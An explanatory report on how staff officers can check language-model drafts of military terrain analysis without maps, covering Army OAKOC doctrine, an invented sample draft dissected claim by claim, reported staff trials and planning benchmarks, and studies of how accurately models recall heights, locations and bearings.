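# Verifying language-model terrain analysis without maps or geospatial data at hand

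## The five terrain judgments and the data behind them

In intelligence preparation of the battlefield (IPB), a military staff works out how the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population of an area will affect an operation there. Terrain analysis, the part of IPB that deals with the ground, produces judgments such as "this hill overlooks the crossing" or "tanks cannot get through that forest". Commanders use these judgments to decide where to attack, defend and send scouts. Staffs have traditionally made them using a map or a computer. Some now ask a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a large body of writing, to draft them, and the officer who checks the draft may have only the text, with no map or geospatial data to compare it with.

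The main public account of the process is the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), numbered ATP 2-01.3. The definitions below follow its Change 1 text of January 2021. A second change, in January 2024, renamed the process intelligence preparation of the operational environment (IPOE). The Lightning Press' *SMARTupdates*, a commercial list of doctrine revisions, records the new title and date. According to a bookseller's summary of the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024), the new name was meant to match newer Army and joint intelligence manuals. The U.S. Army's *Geospatial Engineering* (2024), published two months after the change, still uses "IPB", and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2023) describes much the same four steps under a third name.

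In those four steps the staff defines the operational environment, describes how it affects operations, evaluates the threat, and works out which courses of action the threat could take. Terrain analysis falls in the second step, and its results carry over into the fourth because terrain limits what an enemy can do. The U.S. Army gives the example of a brigade intelligence officer who warns the commander that the ground ahead will force the brigade into platoon-sized corridors, where its units cannot support one another. The same ground favours enemy obstacles, small antitank ambushes and indirect fire. The commander will then change the plan of attack, and if the officer has misread the ground, the new plan may be worse than the original.

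The intelligence section (the S-2 at battalion and brigade, the G-2 at division and above) is responsible for terrain analysis, but geospatial cells generally do the detailed work. The U.S. Army assigns these cells to brigade combat teams and to division, corps and theatre army headquarters. They have digital mapping tools and access to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery at national level. According to a U.S. Army fact sheet, a manoeuvre brigade has only one geospatial technician, three geospatial engineers and one imagery analyst. Other staff officers add what they know: the engineer on obstacles and the loads that bridges can bear, the signals officer on how the ground affects radio, and an Air Force weather officer on current and expected conditions. A finished terrain estimate can therefore draw on the knowledge of half a dozen specialists, but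 a language model's draft can read just as well without input from any of them.

### The five aspects

Army doctrine analyzes terrain by five military aspects, abbreviated OAKOC. The first O stands for observation and fields of fire, the A for avenues of approach, the K for key terrain, the second O for obstacles, and the C for cover and concealment.

The U.S. Army defines observation as the condition of weather and terrain that permits a force to see people, systems and key features of its surroundings. It depends on line of sight, a straight and unobstructed path from an observer, weapon or antenna to a target. Ground that the observer cannot see is dead space. The U.S. Army's *IPB Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield*, an older lesson text for intelligence officers, separated observation, which depends on terrain and is lasting, from visibility, which is temporary. By including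 weather, the current definition combines the two, so "the hill observes the bridge" is incomplete without a season and a time of day. A field of fire is the area a weapon can cover effectively from a given position, and it may be far smaller than the area visible from there. The lesson text gives the example of a force that can see 25 km but has only rifles, which reach about 500 metres.

An avenue of approach is a path that an attacking force uses to reach its objective or key terrain. It consists of mobility corridors, which are strips relatively free of obstacles. The width a corridor needs depends on the size of the force. The kind of force matters too, since a wood that delays mechanised infantry may hardly slow soldiers on foot.

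An obstacle is anything natural or man-made that disrupts, fixes, turns or blocks an opposing force's movement, but no feature is an obstacle to everybody. The U.S. Army's instructors told students to explain why a feature is an obstacle and to whom. A river might stop vehicles because of steep banks, a soft bottom, deep water or a swift current, and each is a separate fact that an analyst can get wrong.

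Cover is protection from fire, and concealment is protection from observation. Writers often confuse the two. A bunker in plain sight protects soldiers from fire but doesn't hide them, while a bush provides only concealment.

Key terrain is ground, or another identifiable feature, that gives a marked advantage to whichever side seizes or holds it. Unlike the other aspects, it can't be identified by a fixed set of physical features. High ground often qualifies because it dominates an area, but the U.S. Army notes that in open desert a dry riverbed can be key because it hides and shelters whoever moves along it. The suggested technique is to evaluate the other four aspects and use the results to judge which places are key, so an error in any of them can cause an error in that judgment. If the whole mission depends on holding a piece of key terrain, the commander may designate it decisive terrain.

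The table lists each aspect with the facts that would confirm it. The definitions are shortened from those in the intelligence manual, and the data come mostly from the six terrain factors that U.S. Army geospatial engineers analyse: water, surface shape, soils, vegetation, obstacles and infrastructure.

| Terrain judgment | What it asserts | Data that would confirm it | Facts about the forces |
|---|---|---|---|
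| Observation and fields of fire | From this position a force can see, or a weapon can effectively cover, that area | Elevation of the observer, the target and the ground between; height of trees and buildings on the line; weather and light | Type and height of sensor; weapon and its range |
| Avenues of approach | An attacking force of this size can move along this path to its objective | Slope, vegetation, soil, water and buildings along the whole path; roads and bridges; recent and forecast weather | Size, vehicles and formation; the objective |
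| Key terrain | Seizing or holding this place gives one side a marked advantage | Results of the other four judgments; position of the roads, bridges or towns that the place controls | Mission, level of command, dispositions of both sides |
| Obstacles | This feature disrupts, fixes, turns or blocks movement | Width, depth, current, banks and bottom of water; slope; soil type and moisture; tree spacing and trunk diameter; buildings; load class of bridges; weather | On foot, wheeled or tracked; engineer support; who can fire on the obstacle |
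| Cover and concealment | This place protects a force from fire, or hides it | Elevation, for folds in the ground; type, height and density of vegetation; building construction; season, fog and snow | Size of the force that shelters there; weapons and sensors it must escape, including those overhead |

No map layer contains the information in the last column. A staff with perfect elevation data still cannot confirm that a valley is an avenue of approach without knowing whose tanks would use it.

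The data in the third column vary in how hard they are to get and how long they stay accurate. An elevation grid may record bare earth or the top surface, including trees and buildings, and a line of sight computed from bare-earth data passes through forests. Soil data normally require extensive field sampling, according to the U.S. Army, and even good soil data must be combined with recent weather, because silt that carries vehicles very well when dry turns to deep mud when wet. Most broadleaf trees outside the tropics drop their leaves in the fall, so concealment in a deciduous wood depends on the season. Some streams run for only part of the year.

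Staffs combine all this on the modified combined obstacle overlay (MCOO). They begin with a combined obstacle overlay, which merges built-up areas, slope, soils, vegetation and water into one layer and grades the ground as unrestricted, restricted or severely restricted for a particular kind of force. They then add mobility corridors, avenues of approach and key terrain for the mission. Merging the layers can reveal restrictions that no single layer shows. In a U.S. Army example, vehicles could manage either a gentle slope or a moderately dense forest, but the two together restrict them. A reader who checks the slope and the forest separately would miss this restriction.

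Using the overlay as a guide, the staff writes a terrain effects matrix, a short list of what each OAKOC aspect means for both sides. One of the Army's sample entries, for flat desert with sparse vegetation, reads "observation of 3 to 5 kilometers". In the doctrinal sequence, the matrix comes last and summarises an overlay that anyone can go back to. A language model's text-only terrain analysis looks much like this matrix but may have no overlay behind it.

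### What a text-only model works from

A model that drafts terrain analysis without maps can draw on three things. Its training text may include descriptions of the place, which is more likely for a famous pass than for an unnamed ridge. The planning packet may contain terrain facts that an earlier analyst established, and the model infers whatever neither source supplies.

A U.S. Army operation order in the packet has set places for terrain information. The references paragraph lists the map sheets for the area, and a tab to the intelligence annex (Annex B, Appendix 1, Tab A) describes the physical environment. A reviewer checking a terrain claim in the model's draft can look there first. If the tab is missing, or covers a wider area in general terms, the claim came from somewhere else.

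Inference is harder to spot, because much of doctrine consists of sound generalisations that a model can turn into claims about particular places. For example, the highest ground normally gives the best observation, so a model given a hill and a bridge in the same packet can write that the hill overlooks the bridge. It can be right fairly often without any information about what stands between them. Human analysts infer too, and the U.S. Army allows an intelligence staff to fill gaps in its information with assumptions, provided the commander understands where assumptions have replaced facts. Fluent prose makes that condition harder to meet, because a model can state a guessed height as confidently as one copied from the packet, even in the same sentence.

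Checking would be simple if the reviewer always had the data, but there are several ordinary reasons why the reviewer may not. The simplest is that no map is open. The officer reads the draft in an email or chat window, and the map is on a wall in another tent. The officer could walk over and look at it, but people skip this step under time pressure.

Often another section holds the data. In the U.S. Army, software with full geospatial functions sits at brigade and higher, while vehicle-mounted and handheld systems display the finished products. A battalion officer who wants a visibility calculation will usually have to request one. Brigade staffs do not always have specialists available either. Trajectory Magazine's *The Case for Geospatial Integration in Brigade Planning & Execution* reports that geospatial personnel rarely attend the planning conferences before large exercises and rarely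 bring their digital systems when they do, which leaves the staff with rudimentary analysis from a map. Security rules can also separate people from data. Someone must manually review the Army's shared map data before it moves between networks of different classification, so a staff may have its language model on one network and its elevation data on another.

Some reviewers have the file but cannot use it because they lack a licence for a geographic information system (GIS), the software that stores map layers and computes slope or visibility from them, or lack training in it. Sometimes the data do not exist. The U.S. Army acknowledges that standard topographic maps and databases cover "only a tiny percentage" of the earth's surface, and that existing holdings need periodic updates as towns grow. Where data are missing, even the geospatial cell can get them only from new imagery or a patrol.

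### The Hill 320 paragraph

The paragraph below is an invention, written in the manner of a model's draft. The place does not exist.

> Hill 320 provides observation of the bridge 4 km to the east. A low ridge lies between the hill and the bridge but does not interfere with observation. The woods beside the road offer concealment for a company. The stream is fordable. The valley to the north is a battalion avenue of approach. Hill 320 is therefore key terrain.

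It is competent staff writing. It touches all five aspects, and it reaches key terrain last, as the Army's technique suggests. Most readers would find nothing to object to on a first pass. Split into claims, each of which somebody could check separately, it looks like this:

1. There is a Hill 320 in the area, and its summit stands at about 320 metres (hill numbers on military maps usually give the height).
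2. There is a bridge, and it still stands.
3. The bridge is 4 km from the hill.
4. The bridge is east of the hill.
5. A ridge lies between them, and it is low.
6. An observer on the hill can see the bridge over that ridge.
7. Woods stand beside the road.
8. The woods are large and dense enough to hide a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers.
9. There is a stream.
10. The force in question can ford it.
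11. A valley lies to the north.
12. An attacking battalion, which is several companies, can move through the valley to its objective.
13. Holding Hill 320 gives one side a marked advantage.

The six sentences break down into thirteen claims. Claims 1 to 5, 7, 9 and 11 describe what is on the ground, and a good map would settle most of them in a few minutes, though not the present state of the bridge. Claim 6 has to be calculated from the heights of the hill, the ridge and the bridge, the ridge's position along the line of sight, and the height of any vegetation on top of it. The word "low" is of little help here, because a ridge can be lower than the hill and still hide the bridge. Claim 10 depends on depth, current, bottom and banks, and on last week's rain.

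Several claims also leave out facts that no map could supply. The woods a company needs depend on whether it is on foot or has armoured vehicles, and on whether it must hide from a sentry on the road or from a drone. The draft also omits the season, which side wants to hold the hill, and the objective the valley is supposed to lead to. Without these details, claims 8, 10, 12 and 13 are neither true nor false, and a reviewer could not confirm them even with every data layer in the geospatial cell.

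Claim 13 is the one a commander would act on, and its support is weaker than "therefore" implies. If the ridge hides the bridge, half the case for the hill is gone. Claim 10 reads like a helpful extra, but it weakens the conclusion if it is true, because watching the bridge is less useful when vehicles can ford the stream nearby. The valley adds to the hill's value only if someone on the hill can see or fire into it, which is a fourteenth claim that the argument needs and the model left out.

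## What staffs found when models drafted terrain analysis

In 2025 and 2026, officers at several American military schools and in one Army brigade published accounts of planning with language models. Most found that a model can save a staff hours of writing. They wrote much less about terrain, and none described checking a model's terrain claims one by one against a map.

The trials also differ in where the terrain facts came from. Some staffs gave the model an intelligence annex, or a transcript of officers talking at a map, so it mainly had to restate analysis that people had already done. Others asked it for positions or movement times that nobody had given it, which a model can do poorly even if it restates existing analysis well.

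### Drafting from the intelligence annex

The trial that comes closest to producing a Hill 320 paragraph took place at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas, where mid-career officers learn staff work. Thad Weist, who teaches there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Mission analysis is the stage of planning, which includes IPB, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what it faces. Fourteen students did it by the usual methods, and two others used a set of agents (language models with standing instructions and a store of documents) on Palantir Vantage, a data platform the Army uses.

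One agent handled only intelligence preparation. It worked from the intelligence annex (Annex B), the base order and the relevant doctrine. It wrote text for the modified combined obstacle overlay, the key terrain, the likely enemy positions and a plan for collecting information.

The fourteen students needed about five hours, while the pair needed two, including an hour to set up the agents. Weist and Kepley express quality as "equivalence", where 100% means an exact match with the human staff's products. The pair's brief reached 60% overall, and 90% without the slides that relied heavily on graphics. Its intelligence-preparation section reached only 30% with graphics included, because the agent could describe an overlay and give instructions for drawing one, but could not produce the map.

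Both percentages compare one team's brief with the other's, so they don't measure accuracy. The 30% reflects the missing maps and doesn't mean that 70% of the terrain analysis was wrong. The 90% doesn't show that 90% of the terrain claims were right, because both teams worked from the same scenario. If Annex B gave the wrong load class for a bridge, both teams could repeat it and their briefs would still match. Weist and Kepley don't explain who assigned the percentages or what counted as a match.

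They call the agent's text descriptions "accurate", including its details of the obstacle overlay, but they describe no check against a map. The text may have matched Annex B, what the fourteen students wrote, or the actual ground. A commander could rely on it to decide whether tanks can use a valley only if it matched the ground. It is also unclear how much terrain detail the agent had to supply. If Annex B already listed the avenues of approach and the key terrain, the agent mainly had to copy and arrange them. If the annex had little detail, the agent must have inferred the rest, and getting that right would be far more impressive. The article includes neither the annex nor the agent's terrain text, so readers cannot check.

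Weist and Kepley accept that officers may trust polished, doctrinally fluent output too readily, and that junior officers may lose skills they no longer practise. Their general answer is that rigorous human validation, training in how to task an AI system, and continued oversight by the commander and staff reduce those risks. They argue that officers should treat a model's output with the same "healthy skepticism" as any other staff recommendation.

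This advice is sound for terrain, but it leaves out what the validator should check against. An officer with only Annex B can confirm that the agent copied the annex faithfully, but not whether a ridge hides a bridge. When questioned, a human analyst can answer that he ran a visibility calculation or drove the road last week, but a model that worked only from documents has done neither.

The staffs that gain most from such an agent may also be the least able to check it. The experiment tested in part whether agents could fill gaps in a staff's expertise, and Weist and Kepley conclude that they can for intelligence preparation. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) similarly report that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most during mission analysis, and more readily outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he was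 much more eager to use it when the exercise put him in a logistics or information job. An officer who has never done terrain analysis would presumably rely on the model for that too, and would be less likely than a geospatial engineer to question a sentence about a low ridge.

The length of model-written updates also makes them harder to check. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Weist describes a two-week exercise in which a model played the corps headquarters above a division staff of 61 students and produced geospatial and intelligence updates. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20. That may be good for training, since an invented update becomes part of the scenario. On a real operation, somebody would have to check all 20 pages, because, as Weist warns, such models produce plausible but erroneous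 outputs.

### Drafting from what officers say at a map

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division used language models at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades fight a simulated battle against a resident opposing force. Three of its captains describe the staff work in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In the use they consider most important, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and spent twenty minutes describing the terrain, routes, objectives, and phase lines that coordinate movement for a defensive operation. Intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and thirty minutes later a model had written a first draft of a brigade operations order from the transcript.

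The terrain details in that draft came from people with a map in front of them. If the order stated that a hill overlooked a crossing, a reviewer could look for the remark in the transcript and ask the officer who made it. This is much safer than asking a model what Hill 320 overlooks, but the order will still be wrong if an officer misreads the map, and the model can add mistakes while rewriting.

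The captains list several kinds of mistakes that the brigade's tools made during the planning cycle: incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines, time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. (Control measures are the lines, points and areas that a plan marks on the map.) Several of these were spatial errors, and they occurred in a headquarters whose officers had built the plan themselves. The captains say section chiefs caught the mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as validated. The captains don't give the number of errors or match each one to a particular tool or product, so nobody can calculate an error rate, and their list can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

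The brigade used models for other paperwork too. The models extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, wrote a first draft of the mission analysis, and produced timelines. The executive officer had one generate awkward questions for the staff to answer. By the captains' account, the brigade completed three full orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most brigades manage there. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports that the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters AI also processed more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days.

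Bell kept the models out of course-of-action development, the step in which a staff works out the different ways it could fight. The plans officer did this by hand, at the map, with Bell and the operations officer. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," Bell said, so they were not good at this step. DefenseScoop quotes the same remark and Bell's view that defining the commander's intent was his own responsibility.

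Bell's remark deserves some weight because he had spent a year putting these tools into every section of his staff. But it is a commander's judgment, and neither he nor the captains describe a test in which someone scored courses of action written by a model. The captains give a different reason for the same rule. They hold that deciding where to mass forces and how much risk to accept is the commander's job, and they call the model's secondary role "the correct doctrinal relationship" rather than a failure. If Bell is right about the cause, a model with better spatial reasoning or mapping tools might one day be fit for the work, but by the captains' reasoning the rule should stay whatever the model can do. Bell did see one use for AI at this stage, testing courses of action that people had already written.

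### Asking the model for the spatial facts

Army War College staff had met the spatial problem a year earlier, when they used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them. Its lack of geospatial reasoning made it even less reliable on movement tables, which set out when each unit will travel a route. The 101st's errors of 30 to 60 minutes could have the same cause, although the captains don't offer one.

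These observations lack error counts and concern older software. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, repeat the complaint about geospatial reasoning and mention that Donovan ran on GPT-4o in a July 2025 game. A newer system that can run code should divide a distance by a speed correctly, but it will still get the wrong travel time if it has the wrong route length or has no information about a 400-metre climb in the road.

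The July game also shows that people can keep relying on a flawed answer after seeing the flaw. Donovan gave one team an initial plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan didn't work, but one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." That error didn't involve terrain, but a draft's statement that a ridge "does not interfere with observation" could anchor a staff in the same way, and the staff would not have a game half an hour later to expose the error.

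Two groups of student officers, 32 in all, worked around the weakness in a November 2025 war game described in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. They laid a grid of lettered and numbered cells over the map, and each line of input to the model named a phase, a grid cell, a unit, a task and a purpose. From the labels alone, a model can work out that one unit is east of another or two cells away. The labels don't include heights, so they don't help with line of sight.

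The officers also met for 60 to 90 seconds each turn to validate the results, and they overrode the model where it underestimated enemy missile salvoes. Their instructors say that earlier versions, without the grid and several other aids, worked less well. Because the aids were added together, nobody knows how much the grid contributed.

Terrain played a less direct part in another student exercise at the college, described in *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026). A group with no intelligence officer used Anthropic's Claude to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The scenario had already labelled the avenues of approach, and Claude received 40 written reports about enemy activity. Claude's final estimate was a 60 to 65% chance of a main attack along one avenue and a 30 to 35% chance of an attack along another, where the enemy had assembled heavy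 bridging equipment. The students gave that equipment more weight than Claude did.

The significance of bridging equipment depends on which rivers cross the avenue of approach and whether the enemy could get over them without it. Noll and McConnell don't reveal which course the enemy actually took, so readers can't tell from the exercise whether the students or Claude read the situation better. They designed a follow-on system with a separate agent for terrain analysis under the OAKOC headings, but they report no results from it.

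Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tried a model on the step that Bell's brigade reserved for people. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, they adapted Palantir's AIP software to develop courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It showed promise on some scenarios, but the abstract lists limitations including trouble interpreting data, inconsistent outputs and, above all, weak integration of graphics. The abstract doesn't mention terrain, so the study neither supports nor contradicts Bell's explanation. Inconsistency would be a particular problem in terrain analysis, though, because the terrain stays the same between runs of the same prompt.

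### How much of a planning packet reaches the brief

The staff trials are small, and their authors mostly judged their own results. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measures on a much larger scale how well models turn a planning packet into a mission analysis. Three of its four authors work at Scale AI, which makes Donovan. The paper tests twenty models on ten fictional crises set in real places. Each model received a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, orders and a study of the country and its geography, and had to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words.

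Planning experts had written 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten scenarios. Most describe something a good brief should contain, and about one in eight describes a mistake to avoid. Another language model graded the briefs against these requirements. To test this grader, four qualified planners marked a sample of 190 verdicts. They reached a majority on 164, and the grader agreed with the majority on 78% of those. The planners agreed only moderately among themselves, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

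The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right, and the weakest got 38%. Results depended strongly on how far a model had to go beyond the text it was given. The table shows pass rates across the sixteen models in the main comparison. The terrain examples are invented, based on the Hill 320 paragraph, and do not come from the benchmark.

| What the requirement calls for | Pass rate | What it could look like for terrain |
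|---|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% | The packet gives the depth of the stream, and the brief repeats it |
| A conclusion drawn from several documents | 49% | One document gives the depth and another the depth that the vehicles can ford, and the brief compares them |
| A judgment that no document states | 33% | The brief points out that a ford near the bridge makes the hill above the bridge less valuable |

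None of these percentages measures terrain accuracy. The instructions to the models mention terrain once, under the operational environment, alongside the enemy and maritime, air and civil considerations. Models passed 47.5% of the requirements for that whole step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give no separate terrain score, and none of their printed sample requirements concerns terrain. They have released the full set, so another researcher could score any terrain requirements in it. That score would still only measure how well a brief reflects its packet. The grader has no map, so a model that copied a misplaced bridge from the packet would pass.

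About six in ten failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% involved content that the grader described as incorrect or unsupported. The second figure can't show how often models make things up, because the grader sees only the brief and the requirements, not the packet. An invented ridge would lower a model's score only if an expert happened to write a requirement about it. Because the crises take place in real countries, a model could also add terrain from memory, which the instructions forbid but the grader could not detect.

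Where the experts had anticipated a particular mistake, models made it 27% of the time, which came to three to five mistakes per brief. One such mistake was stating an unconfirmed report as fact. In terrain analysis, the same mistake would change "a patrol thinks the stream is fordable" into "the stream is fordable", which is the wording of claim 10 in the Hill 320 paragraph.

Some of the omissions came from the word limit. Without it, the average score rose by about 0.1 on a weighted scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. The models did best on constraints and restraints, which usually appear in the packet, scoring 72%, but they scored only 38% on decision points and named areas of interest. Named areas of interest are places that a staff watches for signs of what the enemy will do, and choosing them well requires knowing which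 ground the enemy must cross.

It isn't clear how a human staff would have scored. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to produce one. The 62% score therefore doesn't show whether models are worse than officers at mission analysis or good enough to replace them.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements for a reviewer who has only the text, because there is no sentence to question. Citations may not help. In one scenario, the packet named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners", even though it cited the relevant paragraph three times. A terrain draft could similarly cite the terrain tab for every obstacle but leave out the depth of the stream, and the reviewer would have to open the tab to notice.

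## How accurately models state heights, locations and directions

If the planning packet gives a hill's height, the model only has to copy it. Otherwise, the model has three other abilities it can use. It can recall a fact about the place from its training text. It can compute a new fact from figures it has, such as a distance from two sets of coordinates. It can also reason about a layout in words. For example, if a bridge is east of the hill and a ridge lies between them, the ridge is also east of the hill.

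The Hill 320 paragraph may involve all three. Unless the packet describes the ridge, the model must have recalled or guessed that it is "low". The model may also have recalled "4 km to the east", or calculated it from two grid references in the packet. The difference matters because the best models are now very good at this calculation but still poor at recall.

Researchers have tested these abilities mostly on cities and countries rather than on hills and fords. The models they used came out between 2022 and the end of 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, so the older scores are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how often those errors occur today.

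### Heights from memory

In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues tested how accurately language models state ground heights from memory. They asked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the ground height at each of 840 points on a 10 km grid over Austria. They asked each question five times and compared the median answer with the official elevation model.

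GPT-4o's heights were on average 114 m too low, and Gemini's were 44 m too low. These averages understate the errors because heights that are too high cancel out heights that are too low. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the errors scatter, were 344 m for GPT-4o and 394 m for Gemini. Combining the average error with the scatter gives a typical error of about 360 m for GPT-4o and 400 m for Gemini, so Gemini was slightly less accurate at individual points despite its better average. The largest errors were over 1,300 m for GPT-4o and over 1,700 m for Gemini.

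Some of this error comes from the comparison. The models gave the height of a single point, but the reference was the median height of a 10 km cell. In the Alps, one cell can contain both a valley floor and a summit more than a thousand metres above it, so a model could give the exact height of the point and still appear to be hundreds of metres off. This mismatch should inflate the scatter of the errors much more than their average, since some points lie above their cell's median and others below it. The models therefore probably do tend to underestimate heights, but their errors are less scattered than the comparison suggests, by an unknown amount.

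Even a third of that scatter would make many terrain judgments unreliable. If the ridge in front of Hill 320 is 100 m higher than the draft assumes, it may well hide the bridge. But both models reproduced Austria's overall relief, so a statement such as "the ground rises towards the west" deserves more trust than a height in metres.

Indirect evidence from a newer model also suggests that models are least accurate about mountains. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the mean July air temperature at 15,395 land points around the world and compared the answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. GPT-5, released in 2025, was typically off by about 2 °C on ground below 500 m and by more than 11 °C on ground above 2,500 m, where its answers were mostly far too warm. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C for each kilometre of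 height, so an answer 10 °C too warm would be right for ground about 1.5 km lower.

We can't tell from the temperatures whether GPT-5 got the height wrong or got it right but failed to adjust for it. Only about 4% of the points lay above 2,500 m, and 90% lay below 1,500 m, where the errors were much smaller. Relying on a model's memory is riskier for a staff planning in mountains than for one planning in flat country, and heights matter more in mountains.

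Place names helped the models in this study. When Kuznetsov and colleagues removed the country, region and nearest city from the prompt and left only the coordinates, errors grew by 27% on average, and by 51% for GPT-5-mini. They suggest that training text links climate to place names more strongly than to coordinates. The same is probably true of terrain, and military writing often identifies features only by a grid reference or a number. A hill number gives the height, which makes claim 1 in the Hill 320 paragraph safer than anything the paragraph says about the ridge. But the number does little to help a model recall other facts about the hill, since any hilly country has many hills 320 m high.

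### Locations from memory

Abbasi and colleagues also asked each model 100 times for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in the centre of Innsbruck. They requested six decimal places, which implies a precision of about 10 cm. The root-mean-square error was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini.

GPT-4o's answers were spread out, mostly from north to south, around a point about 220 m from the column. Gemini's were much closer together, mostly within about 45 m of their average, but that average was about 316 m too far north. A reviewer who asked Gemini several times would have seen nearly the same answer each time and might have mistaken consistency for accuracy.

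Several better-known sights, including the Golden Roof and the Court Church, stand north of the column. Abbasi and colleagues think these sights biased the estimates northward. The result for one monument can't prove that, but a much larger test found a similar bias towards well-known places.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tests 14 models on 17 tasks involving coordinates, without any tools. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.1, date from late 2025. In one task, models name the city at a given coordinate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right city 23.0% of the time, and the average was 7.3%. The same model named the right country 96.5% of the time and the right province 72.9% of the time.

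Wrong answers often named a larger place nearby. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, about 50 km away in the same province. The scoring is strict in that a model gets no credit for naming a neighbouring city, even when the point lies close to the boundary. However, a 50 km error is too large for military terrain analysis, since it would place a brigade in the wrong valley.

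Shared names cause a related mistake. In another task, GPT-4.1 mistook Rye in Australia for the English town and so answered incorrectly. Villages often share names too, so a model could describe the real woods and stream of a better-known village in another district, and nothing in the description would look invented.

Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates at random, with typical shifts from 10 m to 1 km, and the scores hardly changed. They conclude that the models have a general knowledge of geography and haven't simply memorised pairs of coordinates and names. The result fits equally well with the models' knowledge being much coarser than a kilometre, since moving a point by a kilometre would then make no difference to their answers. This matters for terrain analysis because a kilometre can separate a ridge from the valley behind it.

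Another test also suggests that models' knowledge is coarse. Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, models supplied the other to within 0.1° (at most 11 km) only 8.3% of the time. The best model did so 12.4% of the time.

Models identify larger areas more accurately, but their answers still need checking. In the Austrian study, GPT-4o named the right federal state for 81% of the 840 points and Gemini for 86%. For points in Salzburg, GPT-4o was right less than half the time.

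**Regional differences.** Models identify locations more accurately in some regions than in others. In GPSBench, the average model named the right city for 14.7% of points in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 5.0% in the Middle East, 4.5% in Africa, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Scores for calculating distances varied much less by region and followed a different order. This suggests, as Truong and colleagues argue, that the gap comes from what the training text covers. Even in North America, the average model was wrong for more than five points in six, so exact locations given from memory are unreliable in every region.

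*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for recovering GPS tracks. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models did much worse in Africa than in North America, with gaps of up to 50%. GPT-4.1 was an exception, doing unusually well in South Asia, where most of the tracks were hiking trails in Bhutan. A regional average is therefore only a rough guide to a model's accuracy for a single valley.

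The type of route also mattered, and models did best on cycling, bus and driving tracks, which follow established roads. A draft that describes a road march may therefore be more reliable than one that describes cross-country movement, although the study didn't test military routes.

**Types of ground.** One task in GPSBench is closer to terrain analysis. Models are given a coordinate and answer a multiple-choice question on whether the place is a city, coast, mountain, desert, forest or farmland. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 72.6%, and the average was 62.8%. The questions seem easy, since the categories are very broad ("mountain" means ground above 2,000 m) and Truong and colleagues picked points they considered unambiguous, yet the best model got more than a quarter of them wrong.

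The answer key may be unreliable, however. The paper uses the same point in central Brisbane in two examples, with "coastal" as the correct answer in one and "urban" in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 20.7%, not much better than guessing among six options, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.2%. Such a large gap between two models of the same family may come from the test rather than from what the models know. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can judge whether a wood is dense enough to hide a company.

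### Distances and bearings from given coordinates

When given the coordinates of two points, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on calculating the distance between them and 99.9% on the bearing from one to the other, with its reasoning effort set to low. The table compares several GPSBench tasks, of which the first four need only calculation and the last two need knowledge of the place. The terrain claims are invented for comparison.

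| Task | Best score | Average of 14 models | A similar claim in a terrain draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two given points | 99.9% (GPT-5.1 and two others) | 90.6% | The bridge is 4 km from the hill |
| Bearing from one given point to another | 99.9% (GPT-5.1) | 77.6% | The bridge lies east of the hill |
| Conversion to another coordinate system | 90.8% (GPT-5.1) | 39.3% | The ford is at this grid reference |
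| Area of a shape with given corners | 53.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.0% | The wood covers 2 square kilometres |
| Type of ground at a point | 72.6% (GPT-5.1) | 62.8% | Forest covers the slope |
| City at a point | 23.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.3% | The village at this grid reference is called X |

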